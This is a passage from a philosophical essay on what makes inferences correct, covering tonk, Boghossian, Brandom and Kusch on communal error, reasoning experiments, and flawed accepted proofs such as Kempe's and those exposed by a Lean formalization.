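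The two rules still differ greatly. By the truth table, "if the moon is cheese, the road is wet" is true whenever the road is wet. So on any wet morning, modus morons allows a villager to conclude that the moon is cheese, that it is not cheese, and anything else he likes. Modus ponens doesn't allow this. That is an excellent reason to prefer modus ponens, but one has to reason to see it, and it wouldn't persuade someone who was content to believe everything.

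Dummett defended the circular proof by distinguishing persuasion from explanation. The proof can't persuade someone who seriously doubts modus ponens, but a philosopher who already accepts the rule may only want an explanation of why it is valid, and then circularity does no harm. Haack replied that people may need persuading even of what they already believe, since otherwise any belief that everyone accepted would be justified. Boghossian doubts that it is even possible to explain why a law of logic is true. Haack's reply is the stronger objection here because it applies directly to the approval account. An explanation addressed only to people who already approve of a rule can't show that their approval was right.

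### A word from which anything follows

Inferentialism is the view that rules of inference give words their meanings. If rules are definitions, they might not need to be proved correct. For example, the rules for "and" let you infer "it rained and it was cold" from "it rained" and "it was cold", and infer either part from the combined sentence. Someone who knows these rules seems to know everything about what "and" means, and it would be odd to ask her to prove that they are correct.

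In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to challenge the view that explicit rules can be the foundation of correct inference. Its two rules are that from p you may infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q" you may infer q. So from "it rained" you may infer "it rained tonk the moon is cheese", and from that you may infer "the moon is cheese". The rules are explicit and easy to follow, and a community could adopt them unanimously, but any claim would then follow from any other.

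Rules this bad can also be used to justify themselves. Boghossian discusses a rule that lets you infer "all snow is white" from any claim. A defender of the rule can suppose that some claim p is true and use the rule to infer that all snow is white. This shows that if p is true, all snow is white. Since p could be any claim, the defender concludes that the rule always preserves truth. The philosopher Crispin Wright constructed a similar defence of the first rule for "tonk".

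Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962 that a new logical word must not disturb what people could already infer. *Inferentialism Structure and Conservativeness* gives the requirement exactly. Let L be the old way of reasoning and L′ the same with the new word added. The addition is conservative if, for all premises X and conclusions A that don't contain the new word,

X ⊢ A in L′ only if X ⊢ A in L,

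where "⊢" means that the rules allow one to derive A from X. Adding "and" passes this test in ordinary logic. "Tonk" fails it, because it takes us from "it rained" to "the moon is cheese", and neither sentence contains "tonk".

Belnap's test depends on the reasoning people already accept. If the villagers could already infer anything from anything, "tonk" would add nothing and would pass. Dummett proposed a different test, harmony, which compares a word's rules with each other. What you may infer from a statement should match what entitled you to make it. The rules for "and" match perfectly. "Tonk" combines a rule for making "or" statements, which requires only one part, with a rule for using "and" statements, which lets you infer the other part. These rules don't match, so "tonk" is faulty whatever else the villagers accept. Voting for both rules wouldn't help, because it wouldn't make them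 match.

The consensus is that "tonk" refutes the idea that any rules can give a word a meaning and that such rules are automatically valid, but *Talking with Tonkers* argues against it. One argument in the paper's favor is that people who really reasoned with "tonk" would accept every sentence, so "the moon is cheese" could hardly mean for them what it means for us. Perhaps that would make their inferences valid, but among such people Marta could no longer learn from anything the baker said whether it had rained.

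### Inferring without first justifying the rule

Boghossian answers that we are entitled to use some rules before we have justified them. In *Blind Reasoning*, he imagines knowing that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing there today.

Suppose someone may draw a conclusion only if he can first establish that his inference is valid. Even if he somehow knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid, he has to apply this knowledge to the case: every such inference is valid, this is such an inference, so this one is valid. To do that, he must already be able to use modus ponens justifiably, which leads to the same regress as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that people are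 justified in it without having, or being able to have, a reason for trusting it.

He still has to explain why modus ponens qualifies and "tonk" doesn't. In 2001 he held that we are entitled to use a rule if it gives a word its meaning, and that a word means whatever makes its basic rules preserve truth. No meaning would make both of the rules for "tonk" preserve truth, so the word has no meaning and nobody is entitled to use its rules. Someone entitled to use modus ponens may then use it to prove that modus ponens is valid. The proof justifies the belief, though it won't persuade a sceptic.

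On this version, the villagers' practice helps to settle what "if" means, but which rules are correct depends on whether they preserve truth. The villagers could have used "if" differently, and a defender of the approval account may say this shows that practice is what matters. But changing the meaning would only move their mistake from the inference to a premise, and their approval wouldn't make that premise true. Suppose that by "if it rained, the road is wet" they had meant that the road is wet *only* if it rained. Their inference from a wet road to rain would then be valid, but the "if" statement would be false, as the 30 dewy mornings show.

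Boghossian later decided that preserving truth was not enough. He imagines a theorist who thinks water is made of some other stuff, which he calls "aqua", and that aqua is made of H₂O. The theorist lays down rules for inferring "this is aqua" from "this is water", and "this is H₂O" from "this is aqua". For all we know, these rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody can learn chemistry by making up a word. The theorist should have said that *if* there is such stuff, he will call it "aqua", which would let other people use the word while doubting that the stuff exists. No such caution is possible for "if" itself, because one would need the word "if" to express it. Boghossian thinks this is why nobody can blame us for using modus ponens without that caution.

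The argument is ingenious, but it depends on the claim that nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to use modus ponens. Williamson challenges this account of having a concept in his half of *Blind Reasoning*. The logician Vann McGee published an example in 1985 that gives a reason to doubt it. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. They had no good reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, since Carter was much more likely to. McGee considered this a counterexample to modus ponens. Whether or not he was right about English, he plainly understood the word "if". Modus ponens is valid for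 the "if" of the truth table, by which "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true simply because Reagan won.

Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue more generally that facts about meaning can't be the fundamental source of our justification for using modus ponens. Boghossian wrote in 2012 that a proper understanding of inference threatened to undermine his earlier account. If the account succeeds, it explains why people are blameless when they infer by modus ponens, but *Blind Reasoning* deliberately leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion. Someone can be blameless and still mistaken, like the child who grows up in the village, so the account doesn't help the approval side explain what makes an inference correct.

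### What a proof checker does

Explicit rules are still very useful, even though they can't be the foundation, because they let people state how they have been reasoning and then argue about it. Once a villager writes down "if p then q; q; therefore p", someone else can test it on a dog named Rex: if Rex is a cat, then Rex is an animal; Rex is an animal; therefore Rex is a cat. Explicit rules can also narrow a disagreement among mathematicians to a single principle, so that both sides can see exactly which proofs they disagree about. For example, intuitionists accept modus ponens but reject Peirce's Law, even though the law is valid by the classical truth table.

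Explicit rules also let a machine check a proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows its stated rules. To check a step of modus ponens, a simple checker could look for a line of the form "X → Y", compare X symbol by symbol with another line of the proof, and compare Y with the conclusion. If both match, it accepts the step, regardless of what X and Y mean.

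A checker avoids the Tortoise's regress because its rule is an operation it carries out, not another statement it has to accept before it can go on. It doesn't interpret the rule either, so the regress of interpretations never starts. But it avoids the problem of Ann and the bank only because people have already done the interpreting, by noticing that "bank" has two meanings and giving each its own symbol.

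A checker built with the rules for "tonk" would accept a two-step proof of any statement, including a false one. If its language could express the claim, it would also accept a proof that its own rules preserve truth. When a checker accepts a proof, we learn that the conclusion follows from those premises by those rules. Mathematicians still have to agree on which premises and rules to use, and have some reason to think that these lead to truth. They also have to trust the program and the computer it runs on. Programmers make this easier by keeping the part that checks proofs small, so that others can inspect it or write a second checker to compare.

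People who rely on a proof checker must also agree on what its formal statements mean. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. So 2 − 3 = 0 is a correctly proved theorem about natural numbers, but someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will think Lean has proved something absurd. A misreading of a longer statement may be much harder to spot, so everyone could agree that a theorem had been proved when the checker had verified a different one.

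## Whether a whole community can reason wrongly

If everyone misread a statement in Lean in the same way, everyone would infer from the checker's verdict that a theorem it hadn't checked was true. That would be a communal error, in which everyone in a community accepts an incorrect inference. Communal errors are easy to describe on the truth account, as in the example of the village with its dewy mornings. On the approval account they look impossible, because if a community's praise and censure settle which inferences are correct, an inference that everyone praises can't be incorrect. Kusch argued that a man who runs alone can't get his own rule about running wrong because nobody is there to object, and nobody objects in a community where everyone agrees either.

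### Greetings, deer and cows

By 1998 Haugeland had come to reject the kind of account that his conformist creatures suggest. In *Having Thought* he argued that an account of objectivity is fatally flawed if it can't make sense of "everyone being consistently wrong about something". The philosopher Henry Jackman explains and criticises this argument in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*.

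Haugeland accepted that community approval alone can make some practices correct. If everyone in a town greets people by touching elbows, touching elbows is a proper greeting there, and no later discovery could show that the whole town had been greeting people wrongly. But people can perfectly follow their community's way of recognising deer and still call a cow a deer. Haugeland said that objects such as cows can "resist" agreed practice, whereas greetings can't.

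He explained this resistance by distinguishing two sorts of skill. Mundane skills let people recognise and handle things, for example to tell a deer from a cow. Constitutive skills let them tell whether the results fit the standards for things of that kind. Suppose a hunter sees a deer across the valley, walks over and finds a cow. The two findings alone don't contradict each other, since the animal might have been a deer earlier and a cow later. They conflict because the hunter also holds that deer don't turn into cows. If several close looks all reveal a cow, then by that standard the distant sighting was a mistake, even if everyone in the valley would have made it.

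Something similar could happen in the village. One morning the road is wet, but a bucket left out overnight is empty. The villagers infer from the road that it rained and from the bucket that it didn't, and they approve of both inferences. If they hold that rain on the road would also have fallen in the bucket, they have to give something up. They can therefore discover, by methods they already approve of, that an inference they all praised led them to a false conclusion. But if they dropped the standard whenever two findings clashed, no finding would ever count against another.

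Jackman agrees with Haugeland about the deer but thinks a community's standards can be mistaken as well as its findings. Haugeland held that findings can be mistaken but the standards that connect them can't. He wrote that to modify constitutive skills is "to change the game itself", so on his view people with bad standards aren't wrong about the world and are only playing a game that turns out to be unplayable. Jackman answers with Hilary Putnam's example in which we discover that all the things we call cats have always been robots. Being an animal is one of our standards for cats, so Haugeland would have to say there had never been any cats. Jackman thinks there would have been cats all along and we would have been wrong about what they were.

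He finds a similar problem with Haugeland's account of rationality. Haugeland treated rationality as a standard that states of mind must meet to count as beliefs, much as a move must be legal to count as a chess move. Inconsistent beliefs would then be impossible, but people often have them.

Jackman's criticism matters here because rules of inference look more like standards than like findings. If a community's rules couldn't be wrong, Haugeland's view would allow a whole community to be mistaken about cows but not to reason wrongly. But the village's rule isn't that basic, because the villagers could drop the rule after seeing the bucket and go on talking about rain and roads as before. Haugeland's view is more plausible for a rule such as modus ponens, because people who abandoned it entirely might no longer be making claims that could conflict. Even for such a rule, a community's approval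 wouldn't make an unworkable practice work.

### Brandom's scorekeepers

Brandom also wants to allow that a whole community can be wrong. In *Making It Explicit*, he says that the correct use of a concept depends on how things actually are, not on "what you or I or all of us take to be the case" (discussed in Reichard 2010, *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity*). But he wants to explain even this dependence through social practice.

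Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score. As Fossen explains in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, players track each person's commitments, which are what she has to stand by because of what she has said, and her entitlements, which are what she has the right to say. People can commit themselves to more than they realise. When the baker says that it rained, Marta may hold him to the claim that the bucket has water in it, though he has never thought about the bucket. She therefore tracks both what he takes himself to be committed to and what he is really committed to, in light of what she takes to be true.

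Some everyday sentences combine the speaker's own description of something with a report of what someone else believes about it. Reichard repeats Brandom's example of a speaker who says that, in Henry Adams's opinion, the inventor of the lightning rod didn't invent it. Adams isn't necessarily contradicting himself, although it sounds that way. The speaker may be using "the inventor of the lightning rod" as her own description of Benjamin Franklin, and reporting that Adams believes Franklin didn't invent it. She and Adams can disagree about Franklin only because they are both talking about the same man, whatever either believes about him.

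Every scorekeeper therefore distinguishes between what is correct and what someone takes to be correct. Brandom thinks objectivity consists in this distinction, which all perspectives share even though they disagree about where it falls. No perspective, including that of the whole community, has special authority over the others. If one did, Brandom says, it could not be mistaken.

So far, this shows only how one person can think another is wrong. To show that people can also doubt themselves, Brandom asks them to consider how others see them. Marta can say without contradiction that the baker believes it rained and believes that she believes it didn't. "It did not rain" and "Marta believes it did not rain" are therefore different claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The same reasoning separates "it rained" from "everyone in the village believes it rained".

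Reichard objects that Marta could keep score on everyone else while treating her own beliefs as the facts and never wondering whether she was wrong. If she must already understand the difference between belief and fact to see the point of the example, Brandom has assumed what he set out to explain. This is a good objection to Brandom's explanation of how people acquire the idea of objectivity, but it doesn't show that communities can't be wrong, and both Reichard and Brandom accept that they can be.

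In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, his 2000 reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom says that people's practices give facts authority over whether what they say is correct. Once people have granted that authority, they are bound by "what actually follows from what", including consequences that none of them has noticed. This provides most of what the truth account requires. Two people who settle a bet by tossing a coin agree to let the toss decide, but their agreement doesn't determine how the coin lands.

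### Kusch's reply

In *Knowledge by Agreement*, Kusch criticises Haugeland and Brandom, and he thinks that what seems right to almost everyone is "the most we can get in terms of an 'is right'". He holds that an empty bucket can't by itself make a judgement incorrect, because facts constrain what people think only through norms, and norms exist only in communities. Just as a registrar marries a couple by declaring them married in a community that recognises such declarations, he thinks a belief becomes knowledge when people agree to treat it as knowledge.

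His critics say that he has merely replaced what seems right to one person with what seems right to everyone. Kusch answers, following Donna Summerfield, that this objection treats the community as one person with a single opinion. A real community consists of many people who can correct each other, so each of them can distinguish between what seems right to him and what is right. But this shows only that any one member can be wrong, not that all of them can be wrong at once. On Kusch's account they can't all be wrong, just as not everyone can be shorter than average.

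An article in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews on Kusch's *Knowledge by Agreement* uses the motion of the heavens to test the claim that agreement makes judgements true. Suppose an ancient community agreed that everything beyond the moon moves in unchanging circles. We agree that it doesn't. If agreement makes judgements true, either the heavens have changed how they move, or the ancients meant something else by their words, or they were wrong. Most people would choose the last answer, and Kusch sometimes wants to, since he says that people may later reclassify as incorrect what they once found correct. But if the ancients' agreement made their judgement true, it is hard to see how we could be right to reclassify it.

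Kusch is a relativist, so he can reply that "the ancients were wrong" is true by our agreement, just as their view was true by theirs. This reply is consistent, but it gives later agreement no more authority than earlier agreement. If the villagers learn about dew and drop their inference, then forget about dew and return to the inference, the second change counts as a correction just as much as the first.

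Faulkner (2006), in *Kusch, "Knowledge by Agreement"*, raises a simpler difficulty. He seems able to know that there is a jar of beer in front of him just by looking up. Kusch could say that Faulkner loses this knowledge if other people reject his report. But their rejection may be unreasonable, in which case Faulkner can ignore it. Calling it unreasonable relies on a standard that their agreement didn't set.

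### Gamblers and experts

Goodman's version of the approval account can allow for some communal errors, because it treats a community's practice as authoritative only after people have adjusted their rules and inferences to fit each other. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued in "Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning" (1980) that people can make such adjustments and still accept a bad rule. Their example was the gambler's fallacy, the idea that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. They thought many people who reason this way would also endorse the rule after hearing it stated and thinking it over, in which case Goodman would have to call it justified.

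People who commit the gambler's fallacy could cite a logician in their support. Henry Coppée's nineteenth-century textbook taught that if one face of a die hasn't come up in very many throws, it becomes more likely with each further throw without it, until it is almost certain to appear.

Coppée may have been misled by the fact that a six is very likely to turn up at some point in 20 throws of a fair die, since the chance of throwing none is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6 per cent. But suppose that 20 throws have already gone by without a six. Before the first throw, the chance of 20 failures followed by a six was (5/6)²⁰ × 1/6, and the chance of 21 failures was (5/6)²⁰ × 5/6. The second is five times the first, so the chance of a six on the next throw is still 1 in 6.

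A defender of Goodman could say that Coppée hadn't finished adjusting. He presumably accepted the rules of multiplication used here, so he couldn't also keep his rule about dice. But a stubborn gambler could save the rule by denying that the die's chances stay the same from throw to throw. His beliefs would then be consistent, and we would have to count many actual throws to show that he was wrong. If he accepts the count, Goodman's procedure will correct him too, but only because of how dice actually fall.

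Stich and Nisbett proposed appealing to experts instead. On their proposal, someone who calls a rule of inference justified means that it fits the considered practice of the people she regards as authorities. The gambler's fallacy is then unjustified for those of us who defer to probability theorists, however many gamblers endorse it. This describes quite well how people settle questions they can't work out themselves. But Coppée's readers probably took him for an authority. If experts are whoever people look up to, they may all share an error. If they are the people whose methods lead to the truth, their approval is valuable evidence that a rule is correct, which is consistent with the truth account.

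### Agreement under pressure

The value of approval as evidence depends on how people come to agree. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied one way this happens. He seated a male college student in a room with several others who were secretly working for Asch, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came.

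Asch reported that 123 students went along with the group's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their judgements on the 12 trials, while people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group. When one other person in the room gave the right answers, the students made about a quarter as many mistakes. They also made far fewer when they could write their answers privately. Afterwards, some said they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others said they had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out.

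Asch's experiment doesn't refute the approval account, because the majority was only acting and the wider community's way of comparing lines was never in question. But it does show how weak unanimity may be as evidence. Suppose three people choose between two answers, each is right 9 times out of 10, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be wrong together once in 1,000 times. If the second and third repeat the first person's answer, that rises to 100 times in 1,000. A listener who hears only three matching answers can't tell whether they were reached independently.

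### Agreement after argument

Experiments with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason show that people can do much better when they argue. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

| Card | Could its hidden side break the rule? | Turn it over? |
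|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, if it is an odd number | Yes |
| K | No, the rule is only about vowels | No |
| 4 | No, a vowel and a consonant would both be allowed | No |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel | Yes |

Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) counted the choices of 128 people in early versions of the task. Only 5 chose correctly, while 59 chose the cards corresponding to A and 4, and 42 chose only the card corresponding to A. Choosing the 4 is natural for someone who reads "if" as the villagers do and expects an even number to have a vowel behind it.

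David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent found the answer. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75 per cent of the groups found it. Pressure to conform can't explain this. If each member has a 9 per cent chance of being right, a group of five that adopts its majority's view will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Even if a single member with the right answer always won the others over, only about 38 per cent of such groups (1 − 0.91⁵) would succeed. With only 20 groups these comparisons are rough, but some groups seem to have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

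Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member in "Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups" (2014). In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at John. If she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her. Most people say that one can't tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married.

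In two of their experiments, people who had answered such puzzles read an argument for a different answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong changed to the right answer, and hardly anyone changed to a wrong one. The people surest of their answers were as likely to change their minds as the least sure. In two others, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, people discussed the puzzles in groups. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve a new puzzle of the same kind alone.

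Arguments don't work this well on every subject. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) held that a correct minority prevails when it can demonstrate its answer, which requires that the group's members share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Members who are wrong must also be able to recognise the right answer, and those who are right must have the ability, time and will to explain it. A defender of the approval account may cite the first condition, since it means that arguments persuade only people who already agree about a good deal. But that prior agreement didn't include the answer about Linda, which most participants had rejected.

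### What Luria's villagers were doing

An outsider may also think a community reasons badly because he has misunderstood what its members are doing. From Luria's interviews in Uzbekistan, like the one about the white bears, it might seem that whole villages couldn't make a simple deduction. People with even a little schooling usually made it, and Luria concluded from the difference that schooling and new ways of working had changed how people reasoned.

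In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner reviewed similar studies from several countries, including some with the Kpelle people of Liberia, and looked at the reasons people gave for their answers. Those who reasoned from the premises they had heard mostly answered correctly. Most mistakes came from people who drew instead on what they knew about the world, and many of these people reasoned well from their own premises. For example, a man who thinks he should speak only about places he has seen, and who hasn't seen the far north, can validly conclude that he shouldn't say what colour the bears there are.

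In a later study in Brazil, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) asked adults with little or no schooling to imagine that the premises described life on another planet. The adults then reasoned from the premises much more successfully. It seems they already had the ability but needed a sign that the interviewer wasn't asking them to report what they knew.

Given these later studies, Luria's villagers are a poor example of communal error. Their answers fit the coordination account better, because people who depend on each other's reports have good reason to discourage anyone from vouching for what they haven't seen. That rule would help Marta, even though it gets in the way in a logic test.

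### Proofs that everyone accepted

The mathematical community has accepted flawed proofs, even though its members share explicit standards, argue constantly and have strong incentives to find each other's mistakes.

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. He assumed that some map needs five and considered one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Shrinking that country to a point leaves a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then had to put the missing country back and find a colour for it.

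If the missing country's neighbours use only three colours, it can take the fourth. Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Consider the chain of all red and green countries connected to the red neighbour. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it frees red for the missing country. If it does, it cuts off the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

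Kempe's method is correct up to this point. For a country with five neighbours, he sometimes needed two colour swaps, and he showed that each was harmless by itself. But one swap can alter the chain that the other depends on. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. Mathematicians had accepted an invalid inference for eleven years. Its conclusion was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 using a computer.

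The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, use the result and connect it with results they already trust. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that formal proofs that programs work correctly would never earn the same trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them.

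One of their own stories shows that trusting a proof doesn't make it correct. A group of American topologists and a group of Japanese ones published contradictory results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, and each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's work, but neither could. Later, a third group found another proof that supported the Americans. Even while both original proofs stood, at least one had to be wrong, however many people approved of them.

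The classification of finite simple groups was the largest test of this social process. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had verified. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

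The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and omitted conditions, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the published arguments that were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. The 1986 proof relied on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). But the theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it in a different way.

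De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody is going to read 43.1 million lines, but they didn't foresee that a checker could find a mistake readers had missed for forty years. People still have to examine what the checker has verified, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code.

Another case suggests that such mistakes can survive because experts trust an author enough to accept an unproved step. Axiom's system also found a gap in a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976, where he had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called his colleagues about the gap. As he describes it in QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, their reaction was that it made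 sense and that "Aumann knows this".

In most of these examples, the proof was wrong but the theorem was still true. The article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof" (Wheeler, 2024) describes another such case, in which Antoine Chambert-Loir discovered the error and the proof was quickly repaired. Theorems probably survive these errors because mathematicians also try them out on examples, prove them in several ways and notice when they lead to absurd results, so confidence in a theorem rarely depends on one published argument.

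Sometimes, however, the theorem is false too. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a result, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to it. Voevodsky continued to believe the result until 2013, when he found the mistake himself. He later wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

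On the truth account, all of these are errors by the whole community. Kempe's inference was incorrect in 1880, when nobody knew it, and the truth of his conclusion doesn't make the inference any better. Similarly, a villager who infers rain from a wet road reasons badly even on mornings when it has rained.

The approval account, in its simple form, implies that Kempe's proof was correct until 1890 and the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem until 2026. This makes it hard to say what Heawood and Axiom discovered. Their counterexamples led mathematicians to withdraw their approval, so the withdrawal can't be what made the proofs faulty. Goodman's version handles this better. Mathematicians had long agreed that a single counterexample defeats a general claim, so these proofs were already wrong by mathematicians' own standards, though nobody had noticed. A defender of the approval account can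 therefore admit that a whole profession may be wrong about a particular inference. But the failure of Kempe's method on Heawood's map is a fact about maps that was true before anyone drew that map, and it doesn't depend on anyone's practice.

The coordination account explains both why mathematicians missed the errors and how they responded. Few people can check 15,000 pages, so most mathematicians used the classification as Marta uses the baker's report, trusting others to have reasoned as they would have themselves. This saves a lot of work, but if everyone relies on a step because everyone else does, nobody may be checking it. When a counterexample turned up, group theorists had good reason to care about it, even though it disturbed a decades-old agreement. Several of the experts whose work the classification rests on are now advising Axiom on a list of the errors, which the company plans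 to publish.

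## From truth-preservation to what a person should believe

Heawood's map showed in 1890 that Kempe's inference was incorrect, but it didn't settle whether mathematicians should go on believing that four colours are enough for any map or doubt it until someone found a better proof. Even a good proof doesn't by itself settle what people should believe. Its validity is a fact about its premises and conclusion, but norms of reasoning apply to people, who have limited time, mistaken beliefs and other evidence. Philosophers call a statement that connects a fact about validity to what someone ought to believe or infer a bridge principle.

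### Harman's challenge

The obvious bridge principle is that if your beliefs imply something, you ought to believe it. Harman, who held that the rules of logic are not rules for revising beliefs, doubted that this or any other bridge principle would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases against the obvious one.

Suppose a man believes that it rained and that rain always wets the street, but then sees that the street is dry. He should give up one of those beliefs, but the principle that people should believe whatever their beliefs imply requires him to believe that the street is wet. John Broome pointed out that, because every proposition implies itself, the principle would also require people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they came to believe it.

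Other consequences are not worth drawing. "It rained" implies "it rained or the moon is cheese" and infinitely many other sentences of the form "it rained or...". Harman thought people should avoid cluttering their minds with such trivial consequences. Some consequences are also too hard for anyone to derive. The axioms of arithmetic may imply an interesting theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and it would be absurd to say that everyone who accepts the axioms ought to believe it.

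### Eighteen bridge principles

In an unpublished 2004 paper, John MacFarlane looked for a better principle by varying the obvious one in three ways. The word "ought" can become "may" or "has a reason to". The principle can be about believing the conclusion, or only about not disbelieving it. And the "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and the conclusion separately, or to the whole combination of beliefs. Together these options give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles.

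What the "ought" governs makes a large difference. If you ought not to drink and drive, you can comply by staying sober or by leaving the car at home. Similarly, if you ought not to combine certain beliefs, you can choose which one to give up. Here are three of the principles, each of which applies when some premises imply a conclusion:

| Principle | Dry street | Trivial consequences | Proofs beyond anyone's reach |
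|---|---|---|---|
| If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| You ought either to believe the conclusion or to give up a premise | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| You ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion | Passes | Passes | Fails for anyone who disbelieves the theorem |

The second principle lets the man with the dry street stop believing that it rained. But it also requires anyone who believes that it rained to either form the belief about rain and cheese or give up the one about rain. The third principle avoids this, because someone who has never thought about rain and cheese doesn't disbelieve anything about them. But under the third principle, a mathematician who guesses wrongly about a theorem that nobody could prove is still at fault.

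We could excuse the mathematician by restricting the principle to implications a person knows about. MacFarlane objected that people study logic to find out how they ought to revise their beliefs, so those obligations must exist before people discover them. On the restricted principle, a villager could escape criticism by never learning any logic. Replacing "ought" with "has a reason to" would also excuse the mathematician, but it seems too lenient in simple cases. Someone who firmly believes that it rained and that rain wets the road is reasoning badly if they deny that the road is wet because some other consideration seems weightier.

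*Ought-Contextualism and Reasoning* keeps the "ought" but makes it depend on what we take as given. Whether you ought to dive in to save a drowning person depends on whether we take it as given that you can swim. Likewise, the man ought to infer that the street is wet given only his beliefs about rain, but he ought not to believe it given everything he can see. A good inference can therefore lead from one bad belief to another. This distinction helps explain what makes an inference correct, but it makes validity only part of the answer to what he should believe in the end.

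### A history with 300 claims

Marta writes a history of the village containing 300 claims, and she has checked each one well enough for it to be 99 per cent likely to be true. Suppose the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. She believes all 300. Their conjunction, the claim that every one of them is true, follows validly, but its probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She should expect about three mistakes, and she sensibly writes in her preface that the book must contain some.

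Marta now disbelieves something her own beliefs imply. D. C. Makinson described this preface paradox in 1965, and it is a problem even for the best of the three principles in the table. Cutting a few claims wouldn't help her, since she doesn't know which are wrong. She would have to cut the book to 68 claims to make it more likely than not to be free of mistakes.

MacFarlane accepts that Marta can't do everything she ought to do, because logic requires one thing of her and modesty about her own research requires another. His position is consistent, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

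Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency is a separate requirement. If someone believes both that it rained and that it didn't, he would say the fault is that at least one of these beliefs goes against the evidence. Dropping the better supported belief would make the person consistent but would be no improvement. Kolodny's explanation works well for a direct contradiction. But Marta has good evidence for each of her 300 claims and for the admission in her preface, so a person can apparently have inconsistent beliefs without any of them going against the evidence.

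Hartry Field's solution is a bridge principle for degrees of belief. Let the uncertainty of a claim, u, be 1 minus a person's credence in it. If premises A₁ to Aₙ imply a conclusion C, her credences ought to satisfy

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. Suppose a villager has a credence of 0.9 that it rained and 0.95 that if it rained, the road is wet. His uncertainties about these premises are 0.1 and 0.05, so his uncertainty about the wet road should be at most 0.15 and his credence in it at least 0.85.

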